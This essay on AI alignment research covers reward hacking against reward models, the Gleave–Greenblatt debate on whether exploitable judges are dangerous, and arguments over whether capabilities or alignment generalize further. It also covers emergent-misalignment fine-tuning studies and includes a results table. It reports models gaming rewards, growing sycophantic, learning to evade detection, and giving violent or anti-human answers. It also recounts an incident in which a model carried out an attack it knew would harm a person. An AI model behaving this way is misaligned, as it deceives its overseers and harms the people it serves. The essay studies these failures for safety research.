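A failure of skill in one AI system can cause a wrong goal in another. People cannot score every answer a language model gives during training, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those scores and use its predictions as the reward. The FAR.AI essay calls such a network a helper and treats exploitable helpers as a greater concern than weaknesses in the system being trained, because the helper's mistakes shape what that system learns to do.

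*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem in terms of the reward model's prediction r̂ and the true utility u. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes a policy towards answers with a high r̂ but without a correspondingly high u. This can happen even if the reward model fits its training data well, because training the policy to increase r̂ shifts its answers away from the distribution the reward model learned from.

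Suppose the delivery firm trains a camera system to recognise when a parcel has reached the post room. The system misjudges only 1 in 1,000 of the things the robot might do, such as leaving a parcel under a poster of the post room. A single random behaviour is unlikely to fool it. But if the robot tries 5,000 behaviours and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them fools the camera is

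1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

If the trick takes less time than a real delivery, it earns more points per hour, and training will strengthen it. The robot then learns to carry parcels competently to the poster because the camera system could not distinguish a picture from a room. The camera system's capability failure has given the robot a wrong goal, although this is not goal misgeneralization by the definitions used earlier, since the reward was already wrong in training.

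Something similar happens with reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that policies trained with such models reached near-perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. Part of the gain in reward came from changes in style. The paper also cites a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models delay the decline in true performance but do not prevent it.

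The danger depends on how strongly training rewards a system for fooling the helper. FAR.AI rates the risk as high when the helper provides the reward, and low to medium when the system only imitates examples or the helper only inspects it. Inspection is safer because the system gets no reward for passing. But a developer is unlikely to discard an expensive model after one failed inspection. If the developer instead adjusts the training and tries again until a model passes, this can also select for models that fool the helper.

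Reward models sometimes give high scores to gibberish, so developers usually penalize the policy during training for moving too far from the original model's answers. This keeps the policy close to text the reward model can score reliably, but it also limits how much the policy can learn.

### How much human feedback can fix

In 2023, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, debated whether weak judges are dangerous or just require more human feedback. Greenblatt argued that they just require more feedback. When a system learns to give bad answers that the judge rates highly, some of those answers appear among the ones people review. The reviewers mark them down, the judge learns from the correction, and training continues. The judge therefore only needs to be right about the kind of answer the system currently gives, not about every possible answer.

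Greenblatt added that larger models seem to need less feedback to improve by the same amount. Fooling its judge would also mostly make a system less useful, so companies would have a commercial reason to fix the problem early.

Gleave agreed that in the simplest case, the worst outcome was probably a system that moves from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but not very dangerous. However, Gleave thought the system could need an enormous amount of extra feedback if people have to correct most exploits individually. Training on known attacks had left other models vulnerable, and there was no obvious reason it would work better for judges. Reviewers also cannot correct answers that are too complex for them to assess, which will be a growing problem if developers want systems to outperform people.

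They also disagreed about the effects of rewarding bad behaviour before correcting it. Gleave worried that even temporary rewards could strengthen a part of the system that works against its designers' interests, and that later corrections might teach this part to avoid detection instead of removing it. Greenblatt saw no reason why occasional training on exploits should have much effect on how a system generalizes.

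To avoid the risk, Gleave suggested that people review the system's answers after a round of training and that developers update the judge. They would then restore the system's last saved version and repeat the round with the better judge, so that the system never kept what it had learned from a mistaken reward. Gleave expected this to be much slower than ordinary training, and proposed using the difference in speed to measure how much the judge's weakness hinders training.

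A later experiment gives Gleave's worry some support. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to game the rewards for writing code. The policy also started telling people what they wanted to hear more often, although nothing had rewarded this sycophancy. Learning an exploit can evidently change behaviour elsewhere. But the judge was frozen during training, whereas Greenblatt's argument assumes that people keep correcting it.

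### Errors of fact and values that nobody attacks

The Go attacks are weak evidence about values because KataGo's mistake about the ring is an error of fact. Similarly, a delivery robot that runs into someone in a cardboard-box costume may give people's safety as much weight as its designers intended, but need better recognition to tell that there is a person inside the box.

Capability failures and goal failures are harder to separate when the mistake is in a concept the goal uses. A robot trained to protect people might have learned a concept of "person" that covers only people who are standing. Because of poor recognition during training, it might not know that a figure lying in the corridor is a person, or its goal might be to protect only upright figures. The correction test could still distinguish these two cases.

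Alex Turner, who also worked on the maze experiments, made a more general objection in 2022. Turner describes a value as a collection of influences on an agent's decisions. Someone who values sweets has thousands of such influences, which lead them to reach for a sweet within view, for example, or plan a trip to the shop when hungry. Deleting a few of these or changing their strength would not stop the person from valuing sweets. A value can therefore be imperfect in many small ways and still lead to roughly the intended behaviour.

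Turner also distinguishes having a value from trying to satisfy a judge. One child might want to work hard at school, while another wants to do whatever their mother would evaluate as working hard. The second child benefits from any plan that deceives the mother, so she would need to correctly judge every plan the child could think of. The first child gains nothing by deceiving her. For the same reason, an agent that wants to make diamonds, and can predict the effects of its own thinking, would avoid plans that trick it into overestimating its output, because they lead to fewer diamonds.

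Even an agent of this kind will sometimes overrate a plan by accident. When it chooses the best-looking plan from a large number, it tends to choose one it has overrated, and the problem gets worse as the number grows. Turner thinks these errors can stay small if the agent considers ordinary plans and has no incentive to look for ones that exploit its mistakes.

This seems a good reason to doubt that every small gap in a system's values will lead to disaster. But the values still have to be roughly right. One critic replied to Turner that if the values are wrong enough, an agent that faithfully carries them out will compete with people for resources. Even if the agent does not look for situations that expose its gaps, someone else might look for them, as KataGo's opponents did.

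The FAR.AI essay argues that a well-intentioned system with exploitable weaknesses need not be dangerous, particularly if it can repair itself. But if nobody fixes these weaknesses, hostile governments or other AI systems could trick it into harming the people it is meant to serve. People can be exploited in the same way, and the essay gives the example of cult members who have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives.

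### Which generalizes further

The inference from Go assumes that skills and values are similarly fragile. Two well-known arguments in AI safety contradict this assumption, in opposite directions. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, and those lessons share a simple structure. Once a system begins to learn them, it tends towards general competence. Nothing comparable moves its goal towards the one its designers intended, because general competence is useful for almost any goal.

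Like Langosco and colleagues, Soares compares this with human evolution. People became able to reason about passing on their genes but did not adopt it as their overriding goal. They kept their appetites for food and sex, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes competent far outside its training but its good behaviour does not extend as far.

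*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, explains why a model might correct flaws in its skills but keep flaws in its values. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that logarithms almost always begin with the digit 2. When it uses one of these logarithms to model a suspension bridge, the results make no sense, so it has a reason to look for the mistake. Suppose the model has also learned to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this desire, but no experiment will show that the desire is incorrect. Whether the model tries to change it depends on its other values.

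Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues the opposite, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. Reward models are often a small addition to a much larger network. People constantly write about human values, so a language model learns a lot about those values while learning to predict text. A system that is unsure whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad, whereas acting effectively under uncertainty takes much more precision.

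The small size of reward models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the added part relies on what the large network has already learned. Go is also a counterexample to the general claim, since KataGo's search helps correct its faulty evaluation of the ring.

Millidge's other arguments are mostly about whether a system can recognise good outcomes, which is a skill, while Soares is concerned with whether it will pursue them. Soares says that a model's ability to answer moral questions is little evidence about its alignment. In the replay of the Mythos 5 incident, for example, the model could state that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out. Millidge acknowledges not fully understanding how to instil values in a system that acts partly without explicit planning, and accepts that a policy optimizing directly against a reward model might find flaws in it.

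Soares's argument also has problems. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that human abilities grew rapidly for reasons specific to evolution, which would make evolution a poor guide to AI training. Flawed skills also don't always correct themselves, as KataGo's lasting weakness shows. Feedback from the world can correct a system's mistakes only if the system encounters their consequences often enough and can learn from them.

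Experiments on teaching good behaviour have had mixed results. OpenAI added a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, to a model's broader reinforcement learning. The model improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking, which supports the view that good behaviour can spread widely.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its final training. Documents intended to improve alignment affected the model's results on tests that resembled them, but the effect faded on less similar tests. In realistic conversations and tasks, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents, which shows that both the good and bad influences were fragile. Neither experiment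 tested what happens when a system becomes much more capable, the situation that worries Soares.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side imagines. This fits the examples of the logarithm and the unwanted desire. As long as people keep checking a system, they can correct its values as well as its skills. If it learns mostly by itself, feedback from the world will still correct some of its skills, but its values may stay as they were.

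### Measuring skills and values in the same models

Researchers can use fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, to see whether the two kinds of damage occur together. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing that humanity should be eradicated. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that others have since produced it with incorrect advice and with examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks. The reward-hacking result further supports Gleave's worry that learning to exploit a judge can have wider effects.

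These harmful answers could in principle come from lost skill. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned a model on harmless data about aesthetic preferences and asked it eight questions 150 times each. Of the 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88%) counted as misaligned, a higher rate than the 4.01% from an earlier experiment with misaligned code. The researchers conclude that one cannot tell from these rates whether the model's character changed, its safeguards weakened, or it suffered general damage.

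Domingues and colleagues therefore measured misalignment and capability separately. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets (104 combinations) and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity. They excluded test items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained to give bad medical advice could not score as misaligned just by giving more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment in the other models.

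If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, their measure of the change is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A behaviour that rises from 20% of answers to 60% has a Δ of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, because its rate has risen halfway to the worst possible rate, 100%. Capability is the average score on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives each model's average over the 13 datasets. The last two columns are in percentage points.

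| Model | Average Δ | Δ for hostility to humanity | Change in capability | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
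| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Most of the models kept nearly all their measured skill. Llama-3.3-70B became the second most misaligned while losing less than two percentage points of capability, and three models became substantially more misaligned while scoring slightly better on the capability tests. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability as Ministral-3-14B, but its misalignment increased by well under half as much.

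Across the eight models, the correlation between average Δ and loss of capability is about 0.66, but it falls to about 0.24 without Ministral. The correlation between average Δ and loss of coherent answers is about 0.73, but much of this comes from the two models at the bottom of the table, which fine-tuning barely changed in any respect. Among the other six, it is about 0.39. With so few models, these figures are only rough.

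The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may not mean that its values are especially robust. Domingues and colleagues used a fine-tuning method that adjusts only part of a network, and it left out much of this model's unusual architecture. The same damage to values and coherence might have appeared if training had reached the whole network.

The average Δ also partly mixes the two axes, because one of the eight behaviours is hallucination, or stating false things, which a model might do more often because it knows less. Hostility to humanity is harder to explain as lost knowledge, and it rose clearly in six of the eight models. The researchers scored only coherent answers and trained each combination only once, so the exact ranking could change with another run.

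A single score for values can also be misleading. On average, the models fine-tuned on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced, yet their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most. One value can therefore fail while others hold, much as KataGo still plays most of Go well despite its weakness with rings.

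These experiments fine-tuned the models, whereas the Go attacks left KataGo's network unchanged and altered only the positions it faced. To test the inference more directly, researchers could measure how easily an opponent can defeat the skills of several models, then check whether the most easily defeated models are also the easiest to lead into pursuing a wrong goal. The fine-tuning results give little reason to expect the two to match closely, since models that kept their skills often lost much of their good behaviour. A developer who found no gaps in a model's skills would still have to test its values separately.
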